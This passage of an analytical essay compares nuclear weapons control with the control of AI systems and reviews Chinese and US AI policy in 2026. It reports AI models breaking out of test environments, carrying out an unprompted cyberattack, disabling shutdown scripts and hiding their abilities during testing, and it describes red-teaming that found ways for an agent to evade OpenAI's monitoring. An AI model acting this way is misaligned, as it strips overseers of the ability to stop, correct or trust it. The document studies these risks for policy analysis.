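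|---|---|---|---|
| Custody and guarded storage | Restricted access to model weights | Good until a copy gets out | Little once the system is in use |
| Coded locks | Encrypted weights that need a key | Good outside the laboratory, poor inside it | None after someone enters the key |
| Two-person rule | Two people approve access or a major action | Good if they judge independently | Good for single large actions, poor for long series of small ones |
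| Remote deactivation | Power to shut the system down | Good if loyal people hold the switch | Good if they notice the problem in time |
| Automatic reports of unauthorized attempts | Monitoring of users and of the system's actions | Good | Depends on whether anyone can recognize a harmful action |

Custody is the part of nuclear control that most closely matches AI control. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends giving people access to model weights only if they need it and only for as long as they need it. It also recommends that staff prove their identity with a physical security key and that a dedicated team monitor how each person uses their access. Most of these measures resemble the controls at Soviet nuclear weapons depots. One difficulty is that training a large model involves many teams, so many people start out with access.

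The comparison fails for theft. A depot commander can discover a missing warhead by counting, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place and can make more copies. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) warns that preventing use becomes very hard once malicious actors or the public have a powerful model's weights. It proposes, among other measures, developing models that run only on specific hardware. This would work like storing warheads apart from missiles, because someone who stole only the weights would have little use for them.

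*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes model locking, the nearest AI equivalent of a permissive action link (PAL). AI chips would encrypt the weights during training, and nobody could run the model outside an approved environment until an oversight body granted a key. Agnew's lock was meant to stop people who already had the weapons, but model locking would not prevent misuse by insiders, because researchers inside the approved environment could still use the model.

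Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, hopes that rival states might share "permissive-action links for the twenty-first century," meaning technology that makes AI safer without making it more capable. He adds that it is unclear how this could work technically.

The two-person rule suits a missile launch because a launch is a single act that both officers understand. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that people can easily identify a single harmful action, but nobody can be certain that a sequence of thousands or millions of actions is safe. If an agent took 10,000 steps a day and two people each spent 30 seconds checking every step, each person would need about 83 hours a day. They could approve only a few important steps and would have to let the rest proceed unchecked.

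Approvers may also trust the machine too much. Horowitz cites an experiment in which participants with a very reliable automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than those without one. They missed events that the aid had not pointed out, and they followed its advice even when fully reliable information contradicted it. James Johnson, writing for the Modern War Institute, adds that people put in less effort when they share a task with a machine, much as they do with other people. Adding a second approver does not help much if both rely on the same machine.

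The power to shut a system down carries over well from nuclear weapons to AI, and is more useful there. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, but operators can stop an AI system halfway through a task if it is still running on computers they control. Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that the Communist Party considers the ability to stop AI as important as AI itself, because it fears that someone outside or even inside the party will use AI to usurp its power. Shih was "all but certain" that the headquarters of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had people who could shut its AI down. He inferred this from the existence of such teams at every major Chinese internet company. He said they might act, for example, if a flood of AI-generated content about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, spread too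 fast for the censors.

Anyone who can shut off a system that a ruler depends on also gains power over the ruler. In 1991 the KGB could isolate Gorbachev from his nuclear forces because it ran his communications. A ruler who relied on AI to watch his officials or direct his drones would be vulnerable in the same way to the people who could turn it off.

Monitoring is harder to apply to AI because AI systems act constantly. Unauthorized attempts to launch a Soviet missile should have been very rare, so any automatic report of one was alarming. If an AI system takes a million actions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless actions, staff would have to sort through about 1,000 false alarms a day to find one real problem.

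### Systems that act

A warhead in storage does nothing by itself, so a state that controls everyone who can reach it also controls the warhead, and a strong door and a good lock can provide much of that control. AI agents need control for as long as they are running. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which it says requires a continuous loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening.

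The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that capability alone is not enough for an AI system to undermine human control. The system must also tend to use its capabilities against people's intentions, or someone must direct it to. Nuclear safeguards are relevant to an insider who gives such an instruction, but they offer no precedent for a system that acts without one. Leicht reports such a case in *Locked Down* (2026), in which OpenAI's leading internal model broke out of a test and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling it to.

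*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because even their harshest methods can't frighten a machine into confessing or complying. The paper is right that threats don't work, but operators can retrain a model, delete it, or test a copy of it thousands of times, which no ruler can do with a general. Whether these measures are good enough is a technical question that experience with officers doesn't help to answer.

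An autocrat has more reason to control AI than warheads, because an AI system could become a rival as well as a rival's tool. But he may be less able to control it. The Soviet and Chinese governments controlled their nuclear weapons by controlling people, through divided custody, secrecy, party supervision and purges. Their record is evidence of how much they cared about control and how well they supervised officers, but it does not show whether they could supervise machines.

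### The cost of leaving AI idle

A warhead in a depot deters an enemy, who has to assume that crews will bring it out in time. But an AI system produces nothing unless its owner runs it, and a restriction that slows it reduces its output every day.

The earlier model of a lock needs a different cost term to capture this. The nuclear lock did harm only if an attack came, so its expected yearly cost was *a* × *f* × *R*. For AI, let *B* be the value of a system's work in a year and *g* the share of it that a restriction gives up. The restriction is then worth having if

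*d* × *U* + *s* × *V* > *g* × *B*

The left side, which measures the benefit of preventing unauthorized use and coups, is the same as before. Suppose the restriction makes the system 4% less useful (*g* = 0.04) and, like the nuclear lock, reduces the yearly chance of unauthorized use by 0.0009. An owner with no fear of insiders should accept it only if unauthorized use would do more than 44 times as much harm as a year of the system's work is worth. The threshold for the nuclear lock was 0.44, but it compared harm with that of a failed retaliation, which would be far worse than losing a year of AI work. The hundredfold difference arises because the owner loses some of the system's usefulness every year, instead of only in the 1% of years with an attack.

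If unauthorized use would do ten times as much harm as a year of the system's work is worth, a company or an elected leader should refuse the restriction. With the same harm, if the restriction also lowered the yearly chance of a coup by 0.002, an autocrat should accept it as long as losing power would be more than 15.5 times as bad for him as losing a year of the system's work. Many autocrats would probably think it was that bad, since they would lose all the later years too. The work lost to idleness therefore weakens the forecast that autocracies will control AI tightly in general, but weakens it much less for restrictions that protect the ruler.

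This makes the Chinese nuclear evidence look less relevant. China kept its warheads in the mountains when its doctrine allowed for delay, and it began building silos and early-warning satellites as speed became more valuable. The situation with AI is more like the recent period. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700, or 16% as many, but argues that no leader would tolerate having only 16% of a rival's AI capability. Shih also describes a government that wants both to restrain AI and to develop it quickly. When DeepSeek became famous, officials reacted very enthusiastically, and Chinese technology companies rushed to adopt its models.

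Some kinds of control do not have this drawback. A model that reliably follows instructions is a better product than one that does not, whereas a coded lock never made a bomb more useful to its owner. Companies and governments of every kind will want this reliability for ordinary reasons, so a Chinese model that has it would be weak evidence that the party fears a coup.

### Companies as owners

Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies are leading the development of AI. Fujimoto and Benz, who take this point from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, worry that competing companies may undervalue the national interest. Leicht writes that states have repeatedly taken control of powerful technologies, from tanks and missiles to supercomputers, but still do not control the most advanced AI.

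The U.S. government is trying to change that. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes the government's dispute with Anthropic over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government designated the company a "supply chain risk," and Anthropic sued.

No company has owned a nuclear arsenal, so the nuclear record contains no direct evidence about how companies behave. The nearest case may be the Strategic Air Command, which had its own reasons to value readiness and left the enabling code with its Minuteman crews until it wanted to save money. A company racing its competitors is in a similar position. If it behaves as the Command did, outside pressure will matter more than the company's own caution, as it did when Kennedy insisted on locks on nuclear weapons in Europe.

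Private ownership strengthens one part of the forecast for autocracies. An engineer or executive with access to a powerful system is a new kind of insider, outside the army and its political commissars. A ruler who fears insiders should want his own people in the company, and he faces fewer legal obstacles to putting them there than a democratic leader would. But those people may not be able to tell whether the model is under control, and may concentrate on its statements, which they understand. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) predicts that authoritarian governments will extend their tight control of information to language models. A model that never criticizes the party could still be dangerous when it writes software or manages a power grid.

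### Testing for obedience

An engineer can test a coded lock by entering the wrong code and checking that the weapon stays disarmed. Nuclear inspectors can also rely on physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off.

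No comparable method exists for AI. Researchers can partly trace how a model arrives at its answers, but Fujimoto and Benz think this work is not mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a concern called deceptive alignment, in which a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions is hard to detect, at least at first. When the report came out, researchers had studied this mainly in artificial settings. AI also changes much faster than nuclear weapons did, so a test that works on one model may be out of date for the next.

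A suspicious ruler might refuse to use any system he can't verify, which would strengthen the forecast. I expect many rulers to be less careful, because someone will assure them that the system is safe.

 

Corruption may have left some of China's missile silos with faulty lids, even though an inspector can test a lid by opening it. AI models are harder to test, so officials who would hide a faulty lid could hide a faulty model more easily, and in an autocracy fewer outsiders are free to expose them. This makes an autocrat who pays for control less likely to get it. Democracies face the same technical problem but are more likely to discover their failures, as when Holifield's committee visited NATO's airfields and found failures in the control of nuclear weapons.

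### Whether autocrats would delegate to machines

Specialists disagree about whether autocrats would let machines make military decisions. The AI Frontiers article argues that authoritarian leaders are even less willing than elected ones to delegate important decisions to people or machines. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to order a nuclear launch. The article also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions. The study is good evidence of the military's ordinary priorities but weaker evidence about nuclear command, because the military avoids the word "warhead" in public and would be unlikely to advertise for a system involved in nuclear decisions.

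Johnson takes the opposite view. He argues that a regime that fears a coup or foreign interference may automate its nuclear forces so that it has to involve only a small circle of trusted officials. He thinks automation could appeal to China for the same reason that storing warheads separately from missiles did, which is that it would keep control at the center. In his view, democracies should be more reluctant to automate, partly because their leaders are accountable and have more settled relations with the military.

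Horowitz explains why an autocrat who wants to centralize force might at first be skeptical of giving power to machines but later come to favor it. A fighter squadron needs pilots, who could turn their weapons on the regime. With remotely piloted or AI-enabled aircraft, a few loyalists could run a large force from a command post that the regime controls. The same reasoning applies to nuclear weapons, since a launch would require fewer people and so fewer could refuse. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) had already raised the possibility that authoritarian regimes would use autonomous weapons to repress people at home and stay in power.

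The arguments that an autocrat will avoid automation and that he will adopt it both rest on his fear of insiders. A ruler who trusts nobody will not want a machine to decide for him, nor will he want to depend on soldiers who might disobey. The two arguments are compatible if the machine only carries out his orders, because this takes discretion away from officers and leaves the decision with him.

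Fear of insiders is hard to test as an explanation because it can account for both a ruler who rejects automation and one who embraces it. A more specific version would predict that autocrats use machines to replace the people who carry out orders long before they let a machine choose the orders. A ruler who kept his soldiers but let a machine decide when to fire, while he was alive and in contact with his forces, would be evidence against it. The Soviet leadership's decision to keep a person in Perimeter fits the prediction, but a single case is a weak test.

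Military threat may matter more than regime type here too. Horowitz expects states to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. He suggests a lack of such confidence could explain Russia's interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers, and that North Korea or even Pakistan might find automation tempting. The leaders of all three states also have reasons to worry about their own forces, so these cases cannot separate the two explanations.

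Governments also have a reason to exaggerate how much they have automated. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) surveyed more than 100 British members of Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public about a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened. Some respondents read that an automated system would carry out the threat, and others that people would. Automation made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat and the politicians 9 points more likely to support backing down. Yet the politicians did not find the automated threat more believable on average. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain about what a machine would do.

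Schwartz and Horowitz add that such claims may be more credible from autocracies known to distrust their armed forces. If so, the governments with the most plausible motive for automation also have the most to gain from bluffing about it, so their public statements are poor evidence of what they have built.

A leader can also give up much of a decision without meaning to. The AI Frontiers article argues that no political leader would blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgment, but a machine can shape that judgment by controlling what the leader sees. Johnson gives the example of VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that was meant to warn of an American surprise attack and had no authority to launch weapons. Its input data were often biased, and its output made the Kremlin more afraid that the United States was seeking the ability to strike first.

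## What China, the United States and AI companies now do to keep AI under control

The three accounts of nuclear control lead to different predictions about AI policy in late 2026. If fear of insiders drives control, China should put more effort than the United States into controlling AI, relative to how capable each country's systems are. Xi Jinping's purge of his top generals makes China a natural test of this. If military threat drives control, both countries should be loosening their controls as they compete harder. If control exists to protect the ruler, Chinese rules should be strict about political content and lax about systems that act on their own.

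It is hard to compare the two countries' rules relative to the capability of their models. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, so Chinese regulators meet each danger later. If the gap were, for illustration, seven months, a Chinese rule of September 2026 should be compared with American practice in February 2026. A Chinese rule could therefore come later than a similar American one and still be early for the systems it covers.

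### The meanings of "controllable"

Chinese officials often promise "controllable" AI, and they use the word to mean at least three things. One is that people can overrule a system and stop it. China Daily reports that the 2025 version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, the government's main guidance on AI risk, has an appendix calling for ultimate human control. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor in Beijing, wrote in a commentary that the aim was to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival.

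For Chinese officials, keeping AI under control also means that it should not disturb society and that China should not depend on foreigners for it. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, a translation of a May 2026 policy with commentary, finds that the policy reflects both a fear that agents with real power to act could affect society as a whole and a preference for domestic chips and operating systems.

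Officials who promise "controllable" AI could be worried about a model that ignores an order to stop, a chatbot that spreads rumors, or a chip supply that Washington can cut off. How often they use the word is very weak evidence of which problem they are working on.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes how the framework has addressed runaway systems more fully with each version. The first version, from September 2024, did not rule out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control." In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control."

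The latest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out on September 14. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, prepared it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In the preface, the committee warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate and may advance beyond people's ability to predict and control it. A box in the text describes models that disabled the script for shutting them down, hid their abilities when they recognized a test, and broke out of test environments into real systems outside them. Guidance on managing the risks of agents fills nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese text.

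A government that cared only about political obedience would have little reason to write this. The date of the first version also slightly supports the argument from fear of insiders, since Chinese officials described loss of control well before anyone reported a Chinese model escaping a test.

On the other hand, TC260 attributes the examples in the box to industry reports, and the escape into outside systems closely resembles the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July. Chinese regulators may have been reading about American failures. There is now a Chinese case too, since Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot, got around a testing sandbox run by Britain's AI Security Institute in August.

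The framework is also not law. In a state broadcaster interview carried in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng calls it a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to, but not a compulsory one. The framework's opening principles make promoting innovation the "first priority."

China had published three versions of its AI safety governance framework by 2026. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), another state media report, quotes Wang Zhiwei, a division head at a technical center of the Cyberspace Administration, as saying that China still urgently needed regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. If nobody regularly tests the guardrails, the government can't know whether companies are following the guidance.

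### Rules that bind Chinese companies

China's binding rules mostly concern content and the treatment of users. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the Communist Party's focus on information content as unwavering, even as its technical advisers worry more about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

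Enforcement follows the same pattern. According to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), it intensified this year mainly because of rules on labelling AI-generated content, along with new sector-specific rules. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) lists Jianying and Jimeng AI among the apps the Cyberspace Administration punished for labelling violations.

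The rule with the most visible results covers AI that imitates human personalities for sustained emotional interaction. It took effect on July 15, 2026. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reported that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen had both announced they would drop their personalized agents on that day. An industry observer told Ma and Zhang that the companies may also have wanted to spend less on a business with poor prospects.

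China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) adds that the rule exempts customer service bots and workplace assistants. A workplace agent with access to a company's files and accounts could do far more damage by acting without orders than a virtual companion, so loss of control can't have been the regulators' main concern.

Only some of these rules are good evidence that Chinese control protects the party. The demand for socialist values plainly protects it. Labels on synthetic video and limits on emotional manipulation are ordinary consumer protection, and the European Union also has transparency rules for AI, which took effect on August 2, according to Mills. Content is also easier to inspect than an agent's willingness to be shut down, so a government with no political motive might still have written binding rules for content first.

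China's rules on loss of control may yet become binding. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* mentions two projects for mandatory standards in TC260's AI security group. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) summarizes November reports of broader standards and legislation, with no timetable.

### Agents and the pressure to deploy them

China's closest counterpart to nuclear use control is the May 2026 policy on AI agents, issued by its internet, planning and industry regulators. The policy divides decisions into those only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorization, and those the agent may make alone. Users keep the final say over all of them. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents, and can require registration, testing and recalls.

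According to The Straits Times, the policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents. The Geopolitechs translation reads more like a research program, with instructions to "develop," "study" and "explore" such tools. In a Sinocism translation, an official answering questions about the policy named "unauthorized actions" and "behavioral loss-of-control" among the risks. The concern is therefore genuine, but it is much less clear how much the policy obliges companies to do.

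The same policy promotes agents in factories, hospitals, courts and public security, an approach Geopolitechs sums up as "deploy first, govern along the way." Caixin Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026) reports a target of 70% adoption for smart terminals and agents by 2027. Setting a deadline for putting agents into police work suggests that China's leaders do not see them as a possible tool for a coup.

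Many Chinese specialists think that Americans who fear runaway agents assume those agents will have unlimited resources and permissions. In practice, they say, people can cap an agent's computing power, credit and access, or turn it off. This argument is reasonable for an agent that works for one company on that company's computers, but it is weaker for the models in TC260's own examples, which disabled the off switch or broke out of the environment where the limits applied.

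### Published weights and export controls

Leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download, which is the best evidence against a Chinese policy of tight custody over AI. China keeps nearly all of its warheads apart from its missiles, but it allows companies to give away model weights, the closest AI equivalent of a warhead. TC260 acknowledges in the framework that users can remove an open model's safety mechanisms and that developers can't repair every copy.

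The argument from fear can still hold if Chinese leaders think today's open models are too weak to help a plotter. A model that everyone has also gives no single general an advantage. But the government would then have to change its policy as the models improved, and so far it has chosen to keep open models exempt.

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through apps and websites. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The controls would not make models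 easier to stop, and because they would mostly determine which foreigners get Chinese technology, they fit rivalry with the United States better than fear of people inside China.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who heads the security police, has also written about AI mainly in terms of rivalry with the United States. The day before the new framework came out, he wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Given his job, he probably also worries about disloyal officials with access to AI, but he would be unlikely to discuss them in a public article.

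### American orders and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The US government began with a light policy and then acted more forcefully. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the result is a licensing system in practice.

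A democracy competing hard with China kept a company's best products off the market for 19 days. This is some evidence against the views that military threat loosens control and that only autocracies will restrict AI firmly. No leading Chinese model faced a comparable restriction, although Chinese regulators have had less capable models to worry about.

Export controls keep technology from foreigners, so the department's action may have had more to do with who could use the models than with whether their operators could stop them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that the government would not disclose how the framework worked. Outsiders can therefore see the US government act but do not know its criteria. China's guidance is public and detailed, though it is unclear from outside whether anyone follows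 it.

At least one American state has a law that addresses AI systems escaping control. California's SB 53 makes the largest developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. It took effect on January 1, 2026, before the new Chinese framework and the policy on agents. Mills reports a maximum penalty of $1 million, which is small for a company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing.

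The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that they be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not require a person to approve each attack.

Policy on nuclear use is stricter. The head of US Strategic Command told senators in March 2025 that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans" (quoted in Shanahan 2025). He also said his command would use AI to speed up decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan, a retired air force general, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal launch procedures. He was more worried about AI in ordinary intelligence systems, whose errors could reach a president without anyone realizing that a machine had produced them.

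The US government has also been reluctant to put some of this in writing. Shanahan notes that the original draft of a US declaration on military AI would have committed governments to keeping humans in control of actions critical to nuclear decisions. The published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

### What developers promise and what they do

Chinese developers have mostly made commitments as a group. The newest commitment is a voluntary convention on AI agents, which 20 organizations, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, released on November 4, 2026. A research institute under the industry ministry led the work, according to *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). Four of the convention's eight measures concern building and spreading agents, through shared infrastructure, compatibility, use in industry and wider access. The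 other four cover trust, security, internal oversight and user protection.

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework with danger thresholds for advanced models, including for loss of control. Concordia also counted roughly twice as many Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI in the year to mid-2025 as in the year before. The papers show that researchers are interested, but companies can ignore both the papers and a framework they didn't write.

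American developers have published more about their own practices, and outsiders have found gaps in them. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, describes a three-week test of OpenAI's internal safeguards. Two researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring OpenAI had in place in July. When the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. It has since responded by extending monitoring to all such runs of its most capable models. There is no public record of a Chinese developer letting outsiders look for weaknesses in its safeguards and then acting on what they found. The Straits Times reports that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies, which Anthropic advocates, though Chinese standards allow developers to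 hire outside assessors.

The best-known comparison of companies is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. Meta and xAI got a D, and the two Chinese companies, Zhipu and DeepSeek, got an F. The institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, cautioned that it graded partly on disclosure, which is less common in China, and that Chinese companies rely more on government rules than on their own. The grades are also well over a year old.

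Even if the index's grades are accurate, they do not split neatly by country, since Meta and xAI scored closer to the Chinese companies than to Anthropic. The index also does not adjust for capability. A company with a weaker model may need fewer safeguards, so DeepSeek's F could reflect a less dangerous model as well as less care.

Nobody outside the companies can compare what they spend on control, because neither country has public figures that separate control research from general engineering. Companies' promises are a poor guide to their spending. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that share. Chinese announcements deserve the same suspicion, especially because supervising all of the country's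 large language models would take far more staff than writing a framework. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites an estimate that China has nearly 1,000 of them.

Restrictions can also lead users to switch to a competitor's model. When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents, it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, because American models with tighter restrictions were less useful for the forensic work. In nuclear terms, the American safeguards had blocked authorized use. Cases like this give developers in any country a commercial reason to loosen their restrictions.

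### What Xi has agreed with two American presidents

In November 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House account of their meeting. Shanahan points out that the commitment is nonbinding. It also covers only the decision itself, not the warnings and advice that lead up to it.

A broader but less well documented claim came out of the talks between Xi and President Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026. When he returned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that superintelligence "should not be allowed to be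 autonomous for major military actions." Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

| Meeting | Commitment | Record | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | White House account; nonbinding | Warning systems and advice to leaders |
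| Trump and Xi, November 2026, American version | Human involvement in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's remarks to CNBC | The meaning of "involved" and "major" |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026, Chinese version | AI "always under human control" | China's account of the talks | No specific mention of military use in that phrase |

The Chinese phrase comes from Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front*. Xi had used nearly the same words in Shanghai in July, and the framework repeats them, so he may have only restated his standard position to Trump. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

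Definitions would be a problem even in a signed agreement. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found broad agreement among states that humans should control nuclear decisions, but no agreement on which actions that covers. Human control could mean that a person must approve each step, or only that a person watches a machine and can intervene. China and the United States also define nuclear command, control and communications differently. In China the term refers mainly to software, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for warning, planning and carrying out orders.

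None of this helps much in choosing among the three views. Either country can easily promise that humans will decide on nuclear use, because both already allow only the top leadership to order it. A ruler who feared his officers, a ruler who cared only about his own power, and an elected leader who wanted to avoid an accidental war would all make that promise.

### Which prediction fits best

The explanation based on fear of insiders fits the evidence worst. China's written policy took loss of control seriously early on, which supports this explanation once the gap in capability with the United States is taken into account. But the guidance is voluntary, an official admits that regular testing is missing, companies publish their models' weights, and the government is rushing to deploy AI agents in courts and public security. There is no good evidence that China makes more effort to control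 AI than the United States does at a given level of capability.

The view that military threat loosens control is right about the politics. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the most advanced AI development worldwide, with China's cooperation, an analyst quoted in *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause on American terms and described AI as a "core sovereignty capability." But the view also implies that control will weaken, and official controls have multiplied in both countries since 2024. Its defenders can answer that AI has improved faster than the controls, which may well be true, but nobody has a good enough measure of control to check.

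The view that control protects the ruler fits China's approach best, because China's rules on political content are binding while most of its guidance on runaway systems is voluntary. But the fit is weak, because TC260 has written more about models that resist shutdown than we would expect if this view were right, and content rules may have come first only because they are easier to enforce.

The sharpest predictions from all three views are also about systems that outsiders can't see. A ruler who feared a coup would care most about the AI used by his bodyguards, security police and military headquarters, and would not publish the rules for it. The United States has classified programs too.

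The public evidence should move a neutral observer only a little, as a calculation with made-up numbers illustrates. Suppose she starts by giving each of the three views a one-in-three chance of being the main explanation. She thinks the Chinese pattern of binding content rules and voluntary guidance on agents would appear 60% of the time if the main explanation is protection of the ruler, 40% if it is threat and 30% if it is fear of insiders. She should then give protection of the ruler a 46% chance (0.6 / 1.3), threat 31% and fear of insiders 23%. If she decides that a fearful ruler would keep his most important controls secret, and so raises the 30% to 50%, protection of the ruler falls to 40% and fear of insiders (33%) moves ahead of threat (27%).
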